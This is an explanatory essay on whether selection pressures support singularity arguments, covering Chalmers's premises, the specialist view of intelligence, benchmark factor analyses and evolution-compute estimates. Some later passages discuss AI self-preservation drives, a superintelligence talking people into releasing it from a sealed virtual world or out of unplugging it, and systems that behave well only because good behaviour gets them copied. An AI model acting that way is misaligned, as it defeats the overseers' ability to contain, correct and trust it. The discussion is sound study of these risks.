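# The selection-pressure objection to singularity arguments

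## The singularity argument and the steps its critics call missing

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines surpass human intelligence and then quickly go far beyond it, because each generation of machines can design a more intelligent one. Many writers also call it an intelligence explosion. Some expect it to end disease and poverty, and others the human race. A fair number have expected one of these outcomes within decades.

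The selection-pressure objection comes mostly from people who think about minds the way biologists think about animals. Every intelligent creature known so far has an evolutionary history that explains both what it can do and what it wants. A cat stalks well because cats that stalked well raised more kittens, and it enjoys stalking for much the same reason. Critics complain that advocates of the singularity describe a mind more capable than any animal's but never say what process would favour such a mind or why it would want anything in particular. The complaint is partly fair, though how fair depends on which step of the argument it addresses.

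### The argument from Good to Chalmers

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and people would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity ever had to make, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

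The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Most careful discussion now starts from a reconstruction by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, who broke the reasoning into steps that a critic can deny one at a time. He uses three labels. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" means a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and this is what he calls superintelligence. (A looser definition is enough for most purposes: a superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive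 tasks.) The argument then runs:

1. Absent defeaters, there will before long be AI. Chalmers calls this the equivalence premise.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will soon lead to AI+. This is the extension premise.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will soon lead to AI++. This is the amplification premise.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a law against the research, and a lack of interest in it. He does not define a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because that would make the conclusion close to trivial.

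The argument so far assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems. Many people reject this assumption, so Chalmers also offers a version that doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Suppose that systems with more of some narrower ability, such as programming, can build systems with still more of it. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, programming ability will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it.

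### What each premise leaves open

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with two arguments. The first, from brain emulation, is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Chalmers writes that his arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained". Engineers might copy a brain neuron by neuron, evolve a population of programs through variation and selection, write the program by hand, or build a system that learns. He doubts that writing it by hand will work but thinks the other methods remain possible.

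Leaving the method open does little to weaken the claim that AI will exist, just as one can be confident that somebody will climb a mountain without knowing which face they will take. But what the AI would want depends on how it is made. Chalmers thinks an emulated brain would probably keep the basic values of the person it came from. Programmers who write a system by hand might specify its goals directly, as a formula that scores outcomes. They have much less control over the values of a learned or evolved system, which result from the starting point, algorithm and training process they choose. He adds that systems which evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species. Chalmers therefore made the point about drives years before Boudry or Heylighen, two of the critics below, made it the centre of their case. He treats it as a design problem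 for later, while they think it should have been addressed first.

The extension premise requires an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Emulation has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers finds learning and artificial evolution far more promising, because researchers can improve the algorithm and run the process for longer.

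This fits awkwardly with his view of values. Emulation would give the most familiar motives but extends least well. Learning and evolution extend well, but they give designers only indirect control over what the system ends up valuing. "Improving" a system by running a selection process for longer also requires a way to pick winners once the variants are better than the people judging them. In chess this was easy, because programs can play each other and the rules determine who won. It is less obvious what would serve the same purpose for intelligence in general. This doesn't refute the extension premise, but it is a real gap, and the critics are right to point it out.

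The amplification premise restates Good's original reasoning more tidily. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some margin, so it can design a system, AI₂, that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and so on up to AI++. This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail. If a 10 per cent gain led to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and kept halving, the total gain would only approach about 21 per cent, even over endless generations. People can try to measure which of these patterns real AI development follows.

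For the chain to continue, AI₁ must also use its ability to build AI₂, and the argument assumes it will do so "absent defeaters". Chalmers assumes that a system with a capacity will use it if the circumstances are favourable and the system is sufficiently motivated. Lack of motivation therefore counts as a defeater, and he thinks defeaters of this sort are the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen. An AI+ might have no interest in making a successor, or might see that a successor was against its interests. A defender can answer that one AI+ that greatly values making a greater AI+ would be enough. Chalmers agrees that it might be, if that system came first, but this leaves open where such a value would come from.

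The objection loses some of its force because the motive could be human. If a company wants a better model and sets its current model to work on building one, the chain can continue without the machine wanting anything, and the result would still be an intelligence explosion. The objection is a more serious threat to the further claim that the machine at the end of the chain would want to survive, gather resources, or rule.

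### Selection with and without a selector

Chalmers mentions evolution once more in a footnote. Less intelligent creatures have given rise to more intelligent ones, so evolution might count as an indirect case of amplification. He sets this case aside because by "creation" he means something more direct. The critics take it up again, and their argument requires a few definitions.

A selection pressure is whatever makes variants with a certain trait leave more copies than variants without it. Natural selection is the change that results in a population when three conditions hold:

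1. The members of the population vary.
2. They pass on their traits, at least roughly, to their descendants.
3. Some leave more descendants than others because of those traits.

Darwin listed much the same ingredients at the end of *On the Origin of Species*: reproduction, inheritance, variability and a struggle for life. Biologists often credit the compact modern version to Richard Lewontin. It is not specific to living things. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that evolution needs neither DNA nor cells, and computer scientists have evolved programs since the 1960s.

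The "because" in the third condition rules out differences in survival that are due only to chance. If a flood drowns half the animals in a valley at random, some lines end and others continue, but there has been no selection, since no trait affected which animals survived.

A breeder who wants calm dogs keeps the calm puppies from each litter for breeding and finds homes for the others. After enough litters the dogs are calm, because a person wanted calm dogs. Suppose some of them escape and breed in the streets of a town, where nobody picks the parents. Dogs that find food and keep away from the dog catcher leave more puppies, so over time the street dogs get better at scavenging and more wary of people, even though no one wanted wary dogs.

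Dogs in a kennel are bred, or domesticated, because humans set the criteria and control which dogs reproduce. Street dogs undergo blind selection, in which no agent chooses. A lineage that moves from the kennel to the street has gone feral. Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction are present in both places, so knowing that a population "is evolving" tells us little about how its members will turn out. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the same is true of AI, and that what evolution produces depends on what the selection pressures are and who controls reproduction. He thinks present AI systems are domesticated, like the dogs in the kennel.

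### Three questions inside one objection

People who press the selection-pressure objection are often pressing different things, and it helps to pull them apart.

**What process would produce more than human intelligence?** In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), the writer Kevin Kelly denies that intelligence is a single scale on which superintelligence ranks above humans. If he is right, a process of improvement would have no single direction to follow. In *superintelligence is a free lunch* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that evolution fits minds to particular problems and makes them worse at others, so nobody can build a mind that is superior at everything, even though one can be defined.

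**What drives would that process produce?** A drive here is a motive, such as self-preservation, that persists across situations and tasks. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that evolved creatures have such drives while AI systems have only the narrow targets people give them, and that greater intelligence would not by itself turn those targets into drives. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces the values of living things to their constant need to sustain themselves, and holds that nothing in the history of AI, which people select for its usefulness, would give it a wish to dominate.

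Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers distrusted this kind of reasoning because he thought the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. Kelly went further, claiming that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially and that there was no evidence that intelligence was. He wrote before the current generation of AI systems, and researchers have since developed the kind of measurements he could not find. Those measurements weaken his complaint about missing data, but they leave open whether a record of past growth can show what will keep the growth going.

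An answer to one of these questions need not settle the others. Chess programs are far better than any human at chess, but nobody has reported one that cares whether it is switched off. A virus has virtually no intelligence, yet it behaves as if spreading were its goal. Someone could accept that AI will become superhuman but deny that it will care about its own survival, or doubt that superintelligence is possible but still worry a good deal about self-copying software.

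The objectors disagree about how much there is to worry about. Kelly regards the AI takeover as a myth. Hoel calls the risk radically overblown, although in a later note to his essay he accepts that he will probably live to see AI of human-equivalent generality. Heylighen dismisses the fear of enslavement or extermination and worries instead about chatbots that flatter people who have delusions or suicidal thoughts. Boudry finds today's systems tame, but he grants that blind selection could in time produce AI with a drive to preserve itself, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI into the wild. Even then, he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world.

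Others start from the same biology but see cause for alarm. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will give AI systems instincts for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich call this conclusion uncompelling as it stands. The evolutionary theorists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think developers are gradually moving towards blind selection of AI, though they don't claim it is already under way. They also think that AI able to evolve could become dangerous well before it is as intelligent as a human.

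## The view that intelligence is fitted to particular problems

Natural selection tends to produce specialists. Camels do well in deserts and polar bears do well on sea ice, but no animal thrives in both. In 2017 three writers applied this idea to minds and concluded that nobody could build a mind better than humans at everything. Kelly published his essay in April, and Hoel posted the first version of his in July. Later that year François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Their argument has considerable merit, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one they drew.

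### The case for specialists

In The Technium, Kelly lists five assumptions that he thinks underlie the fear of a superhuman AI, and counters each with a "heresy" of his own.

| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| People will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AI won't either |
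| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how well other materials can emulate human thinking |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one of the things that progress needs |

Kelly's argument depends mostly on his claims about dimensions and general-purpose minds. He thinks there is no correct way to rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence, because animals are good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. He adds the engineering point that a device that does many jobs does each of them worse than a device made for that job. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group outrun, outlift and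 outcut people, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly expects AI to develop similarly, into hundreds of new kinds of thinking that each exceed ours in some ways but not in every way.

His points about silicon and progress matter less here. He argues that only something like brain tissue will think much like a brain at a useful speed, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. But a mind that thought quite unlike a human and had to wait for its experiments could still outperform people.

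In an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel traces the whole dispute to two pictures of intelligence. In the "deistic" picture, intelligence is a single variable with rocks at one end and near-omniscience at the other. His example is a scale in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that runs from mice to Einstein and beyond. In the "evolutionary" picture, intelligence is adaptation to some small part of a vast space of possible problems, so different intelligences coexist, like the plants, birds and worms on the tangled bank at the end of Darwin's *Origin*.

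Hoel argues against the deistic picture by imagining a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than its current inhabitants. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survive harsher conditions than a tardigrade can, reproduce faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. One can define such a creature, but it could not exist, because changes that help in one environment do harm in others. Hoel thinks minds face the same trade-off. No single network will play perfect Go, spot two matching pixels in the noise of a television screen, move gracefully, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination. A mind that was fairly good at all of these would still lose to specialists at each one.

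Chollet's essay argues that intelligence depends on the body and culture around a mind. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a long response by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes the essay throughout. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the quoted passages, Chollet calls intelligence "situational". An octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus, and a human at the problem of being human. He argues that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes set in a head that turns. He also says that children who grow up without human culture don't acquire language. He concludes that tuning an agent's brain alone can't raise its intelligence indefinitely,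 just as speeding up one conveyor belt can't keep raising a factory's output.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Chollet and Hoel both appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search in the 1990s. Chollet treats it as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. Hoel, more carefully, notes that the theorem covers all possible problems regardless of how likely they are, and he prefers to base his argument on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" about evolution and engineering.

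The theorem is about searching for a good value of an unknown function when you can learn about the function only by trying points one at a time, never the same point twice. Averaged over every possible function, all ways of choosing the next point do equally well, whatever measure of performance you use.

This is easy to check with three boxes, each of which either holds a coin (1) or is empty (0). There are eight ways to fill them, and the aim is to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible.

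| Contents of boxes 1, 2, 3 | Openings in the order 1-2-3 | Openings in the order 3-2-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | no coin | no coin |
| 0 0 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both orders find a coin at the first opening in four cases, at the second in two and at the third in one, and both fail once. The other four orders give the same result. Over the seven cases with a coin, every order takes an average of 11/7 openings, or about 1.57.

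Now suppose that box 3 always holds a coin, which leaves only four cases: 001, 011, 101 and 111. Anyone who starts with box 3 finds a coin in one opening every time, while the order 1-2-3 takes 3, 2, 1 and 1 openings, an average of 1.75. Starting with box 3 is better here because the cases where box 3 is empty never come up. In those cases, the order 3-2-1 needs seven openings in total and 1-2-3 needs four, which would exactly cancel the three openings saved when box 3 holds a coin.

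A set of problems hardly has to be special for some search methods to do better on it than others, according to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. When every function in a set is equally likely, all search methods tie only if shuffling the labels on the points always gives a function in the set. The four cases above fail this test, because shuffling 001 can give 100, which isn't among them. With three boxes there are 255 ways to choose a non-empty set of cases, and by the paper's formula only 15 pass. The share that passes falls towards zero extremely fast as the number of points grows. A set also fails if its functions can't jump by the largest possible amount between neighbouring points. Many real problems are like this. For example, one step on a hillside rarely changes your altitude by much.

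The fact that the world has structure doesn't alone make the theorem irrelevant. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that structure doesn't tell you which method to use. How well a method performs depends on how closely it matches the problems it meets, and someone who insists on starting with box 1 gains nothing from the coin being in box 3. But Wolpert also says that the equal weighting of all functions is a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. If it were a description, it would undermine the way scientists choose methods. They usually prefer whichever method best predicts data it hasn't seen, but averaged over all possible problems, preferring the method that predicts *worst* works just as well. Nobody takes this as a reason to prefer the worst predictor. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter has called the theorem a "myth" with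 little practical importance, since people rarely need to find the peak of random noise, as *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) reports.

So far this shows only that a method can be good at one narrow thing, such as finding coins in box 3. Yudkowsky's answer for MIRI uses a biased coin to show how a method can be broadly good. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the next flip by setting the odds of heads to tails at M + 1 to N + 1 after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of about two thirds. A specialised method that always gives heads 73 per cent does better at first on a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, but Laplace's rule nearly matches it after a couple of hundred flips. On a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, Laplace's rule adapts, while the specialised method keeps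 predicting very badly. Even on a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, the rule does only slightly worse than a flat guess of 50 per cent. People are more general still, because they notice when heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, while Laplace's rule just settles on a one-in-three chance of heads. A general method can therefore do worse than a specialised one on the specialised method's own problem, but in a world with patterns the difference can be very small.

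### A measure that covers every problem

If generality comes in degrees, it should be measurable. Hutter and Shane Legg summed up about 70 definitions of intelligence in one sentence, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version covers every environment that a computer program could generate. The agent gets a score in each environment, with a weight that halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. The agent's "universal intelligence" is the sum of the weighted scores. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program about one in a million.

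Hoel grants that this measure defines superintelligence as whatever scores extremely high on it. But he thinks it belongs to the deistic picture, because it treats intelligence as a quantity that one can imagine increasing forever. He adds that Einstein would score badly, since most possible problems are things like finding matching pixels, which humans are terrible at. Describing a top score doesn't mean that anything could achieve it, just as describing the superorganism doesn't make it possible.

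The remark about Einstein seems to count all problems equally, but the measure gives simpler ones more weight, so a single 10-bit environment outweighs a thousand 20-bit ones. Einstein might still do badly, because people may fail many simple problems, but nobody can calculate his score, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Hoel's argument is stronger about the top of the scale. The nearest thing to a perfect general predictor is Solomonoff induction, which covers every computable pattern and favours the simple ones, and even Yudkowsky calls it "utterly intractable". But we can infer very little from this about whether somebody can build a predictor that is better than a human.

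Chollet also rejects the measure, but for a different reason. He thinks any measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and that the only range anyone can currently assess is the tasks people care about. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skills across such a range.

### Lizards, octopuses and the height of the ceiling

The best short reply to Hoel's essay in The Intrinsic Perspective may be a reader's comment that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and no theorem prevented that. There may well be a point beyond which any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but humans could be far from it. Similarly, nothing can travel faster than light, but machines can be very fast by human standards while staying well below that limit.

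Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the maximum. Some of the best evidence that they aren't comes from Chollet, who was trying to show how specialised people are. People struggle to plan more than a few years ahead or to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They handle puzzles in two dimensions well, in three much less well, and in four hardly at all. They can find nearly the shortest route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. These examples show that the human mind is specialised, but also that much greater abilities are possible.

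By 2019 Chollet accepted this. He still held that human intelligence is specialised, and compared it to physical fitness, since an athlete is fit for many activities but not for life on Venus. But he added that the no-free-lunch theorem assumes an even spread of problems, which our universe doesn't have. He saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and allowed that people might build systems that learn better than humans do, or over a wider range. He also pointed out that evolution favours adaptability, which is how bodies that evolved on the African savanna came to climb Everest and swim the Channel. This is a difficulty for the view that selection produces only specialists.

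Another weakness of the superorganism analogy is that the superorganism has to outperform each specialist at the specialist's own task, which humans never did. No person can outswim an orca, but people with ships and harpoons have killed a great many whales. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the octopus. Human brains may well be bad at running an octopus's body directly, but people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learned to fly aeroplanes. A general mind doesn't need every specialist skill if it can build or borrow specialists. For example, an AI that can write a good chess program doesn't need to be good at chess.

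MIRI also tests arguments of this kind by asking whether they would equally show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. "Intelligence depends on its environment" and "every mind is specialised" both fail this test, because they are just as true of chimpanzees. Oddly, Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one in turn. He would rather call it alien than superhuman, but it is exactly what Good described. Kelly also admits that he could be wrong, and he considers the chance of some sort of AI singularity low but above zero.

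### Whether AI systems have a general ability

In 2017 it was reasonable to describe AI as a collection of specialized programs. One played Go, another sorted photographs, and neither could do the other's task. Large language models have since made it possible to test whether ability in AI is a single general ability or many separate ones, using a method that psychologists have used on people for over a century.

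In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The first principal component, the single weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people, usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of it. If Kelly is right that minds have no common scale, one might expect AI models to show nothing comparable.

They show something at least as strong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied the method to AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance, and models that score higher on it tend to do better on science questions, coding and competition mathematics. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of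 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Some of this is progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at nearly everything, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with sparse scores over many years will look more alike than they should. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one factor explained 90 per cent of the variance, and 77 per cent after he subtracted the general improvement over time.

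Krakauer also thinks the common factor is weakening. It explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released in the next six months, when developers had begun to try different designs. Each group had only seven models, so the drop is suggestive at best. A second factor seemed to appear with the "reasoning" models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, but he had too few of them to confirm it.

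After removing the common factor, he reports trade-offs between benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations turn negative, and the average correlation is −0.24. This average is weak evidence for Hoel's view because most of it follows mathematically from removing the factor. When five tests contribute about equally to a common factor, removing it forces what remains to add up to roughly zero, and this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25. The pattern of individual pairs is more informative. Models that beat their overall level on doctoral-level science questions tended to fall below it on school arithmetic, though even this may partly be because the best models had almost no room left to improve on school arithmetic.

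After general capability, Epoch AI found a second, weaker component in its data, of borderline statistical significance. Models at one end are good at long computer tasks, such as operating a desktop or doing office work, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models furthest towards that end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five furthest towards the other end were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Anthropic had put its effort into coding agents, and the resulting models were good at agentic coding and less remarkable at mathematics.

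These correlations don't rule out trade-offs. Richer households tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, although any one household has to choose how to spend its money. Likewise, with a fixed amount of computing power and data, training an AI model more on one skill may well leave less for another, as Hoel would predict. But developers' budgets have kept growing, so models have improved at most things at once.

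Epoch AI describes two ways to explain the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. If that is right, Kelly was correct that ability has many dimensions, but this doesn't help his argument much, because companies can go on paying for all of them. Demand from buyers would also be one answer to what selects for a generalist, for as long as there is money to train the models they want.

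In his later note in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel concedes that individual AI agents now do very well on many tasks without the switching between modules that he had described. He stands by his principle and still considers true superintelligence impossible. But he now expects that trade-offs won't stop AI short of human generality, so he needs a further reason to think they will stop it soon afterwards. A general tendency towards specialisation doesn't determine where the limit lies.

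## The view that evolution shows superhuman AI can be built

Hoel and Kelly see evolution as a long record of compromises. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec found the same record encouraging. A blind process had produced intelligent animals several times, and he thought this should give engineers "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order" (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom, 2012, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*). He compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects flew long before anyone built an aeroplane. People could therefore know that heavier-than-air flight was possible before they knew how to do it.

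Chalmers uses the same reasoning as one of his two supports for the claim that human-level AI will come. He makes the premise more precise by saying that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who thinks it took divine help or extraordinary luck can see which step to deny. Few people in this debate have argued for divine help, but luck is a serious problem for the argument.

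### Matching evolution or rerunning it

There are two ways to take encouragement from evolution. Engineers can treat it as a sign that the problem isn't too hard and then solve it by any method they like, just as aircraft designers managed without feathers. Or they can run evolution again inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom call these the argument from problem difficulty and the argument from evolutionary algorithms. The argument from problem difficulty goes like this:

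1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce. Roughly, most planets with life would end up with it.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it isn't extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it isn't extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps steps 1 and 2 and replaces the rest with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to run as much selection in a few years as our ancestors went through in their whole history.

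Step 3 sounds obvious, and Shulman supports it with an argument in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*. Random mutation can only explore small changes to what already exists, while people have theories and can plan. People found fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission relatively easy to achieve, though all three are hard for evolution. So if evolution can produce something, that sets an upper bound on how difficult it is, and people should usually find it much easier than that.

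But the evidence for step 3 has to come from the record of engineers, not from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone impressed enough by that record doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because engineers that good could also solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution. The argument is therefore most useful to people with moderate confidence in engineers.

### The cost of running evolution again

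Rerunning evolution would take less computation than it sounds, because most of evolution had nothing to do with intelligence. Computers run on electricity, so the chemistry of the cell would not have to evolve again. Shulman and Bostrom count only the period since nervous systems appeared, which is less than a billion years.

Most of the computation goes into the fitness test, the score that determines which variants reproduce. To score a simulated animal, you have to let its brain develop and observe its behavior, so the amount of computation depends on how many neurons you simulate. Shulman and Bostrom start with 10¹⁹ insects and generously give each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply by ten to cover every other animal. Humans add very little, because there were fewer than 10 million people before farming, with under 10¹⁸ neurons between them.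 Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running each neuron a billion times faster than in real life. The total computation then depends on how detailed a model of the neuron you think is necessary.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per simulated second | Operations per second for 10²⁵ neurons, a billion times faster than life | Total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | from about 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
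| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neuron with many compartments | up to about 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The top matches the table, but their stated inputs give a bottom of 10³⁴, a thousand times higher than theirs. This slightly affects their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, wouldn't be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time did 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that rate would multiply the supercomputer's speed by 10¹⁵, to 10³¹ operations per second, which is roughly their own lower figure but only a thousandth of the corrected one.

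The largest AI training runs are far below these totals. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Because runs keep growing, a more generous comparison is a million chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for a year, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. The lowest total in the table is 10 trillion times that, and the highest is about 10²³ times that.

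A clever engineer could evolve intelligence with much less computation than it would take to simulate natural evolution. Much of natural evolution consists of things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that are always lethal keep recurring. Natural selection also favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a very dangerous place an animal may die before its learning is any use. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder. However, a sceptic might insist that intelligence only evolves in a physically realistic world, and simulating one would take far more computation.

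Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". With 25, a good laptop could do the least demanding computation in the table in about an hour. With 5, the same computation would still take a hundred million of the million-chip computers. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings will be large enough, and nobody has a good way to find out.

Developers have since built very capable systems without rerunning evolution, using a tiny fraction of the computation that would take. This favours the argument from problem difficulty, but less strongly than the difference in computation alone would imply, because these systems learned from an enormous amount of text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced.

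### Breeding minds in a sealed world

Chalmers thinks artificial evolution is one of the more promising routes to AI, but he worries about the traits it would leave in the systems. He proposes selecting for certain kinds of action, so that the surviving systems are disposed to act in those ways. He also proposes creating early AI in a virtual world, where it can do what it likes without acting directly on our world. People could watch how it behaves in many such worlds. If they liked what they saw, they could talk to it a little, and later give it a body and access to its own code.

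He calls the ideal version of this a "leakproof singularity" and immediately concedes that it is impossible, or at least pointless. If nothing gets out of the virtual world, nobody can observe it. And if a superintelligence can talk to people, it can tell them about all the diseases it would cure if they let it out. Chalmers therefore wants to stop information from getting in as well. The inhabitants shouldn't converse with people or read human texts, and their world should have as few odd design features as possible. He expects even this to work only for the early stages. (One of his designs runs the minds separately from the physics of their world. The inhabitants would look for their own brains, fail to find them, and probably conclude that the mind isn't physical.)

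Experiments with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, show that evolution can happen inside a computer, though they have produced nothing like a mind. Developers of language models have trained them on a large part of what people have put online, rather than keeping information away from AI.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who trained as a biologist, heard Chalmers present these ideas in New York in 2009 and was scornful. He complained that Chalmers refused to define his terms, gave no positive reason for any of his premises, and confused natural with artificial selection and physical with virtual evolution. He also asked why people wouldn't just unplug the machines.

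The paper gives plenty of definitions and reasons, so the complaints about them don't apply. Chalmers also addresses unplugging. If the inhabitants are conscious, switching them off would be a form of genocide, so he would rather slow their world down. A system that can persuade people to let it out could presumably also persuade them not to unplug it.

Pigliucci's complaint about mixing kinds of selection is stronger. If the designers score the inhabitants and choose which ones to copy, they are breeding them, and selecting for moral traits at least makes sense. If they set up a world and let its inhabitants compete, selection is blind, and a moral trait will spread only where it helps its owner reproduce. Even breeders see only behaviour, so a system that behaves well because good behaviour gets it copied would pass the test as easily as one that cares about others. Inhabitants of a sealed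 world who have never heard of humans also can't show how they would treat them. Designers could select the inhabitants for treating each other decently and hope that this carries over to humans.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, claims that the argument for the singularity proves too much, because by the same reasoning the singularity has probably happened already. As Chalmers summarises it, superintelligent beings would create so many simulated people that we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would share Chalmers's fear of leaks from virtual worlds, and would be likely to destroy us before we built anything that threatened them. Chalmers replies that they would probably run millions of simulated universes at once, as a scientist leaves a program running overnight, and never look inside most of them. A universe that nobody watches poses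 little danger to its creators, so they have little reason to destroy it.

*The Singularity, Again* describes a seminar at which Prinz also argued that human extinction is more likely than a singularity. The possible causes he listed included a pandemic, an alien attack and a depressed teenager with a "nanonuke". His argument conflicts with Chalmers's view less than it seems to, because Chalmers claimed only that superintelligence will come if nothing like this prevents it.

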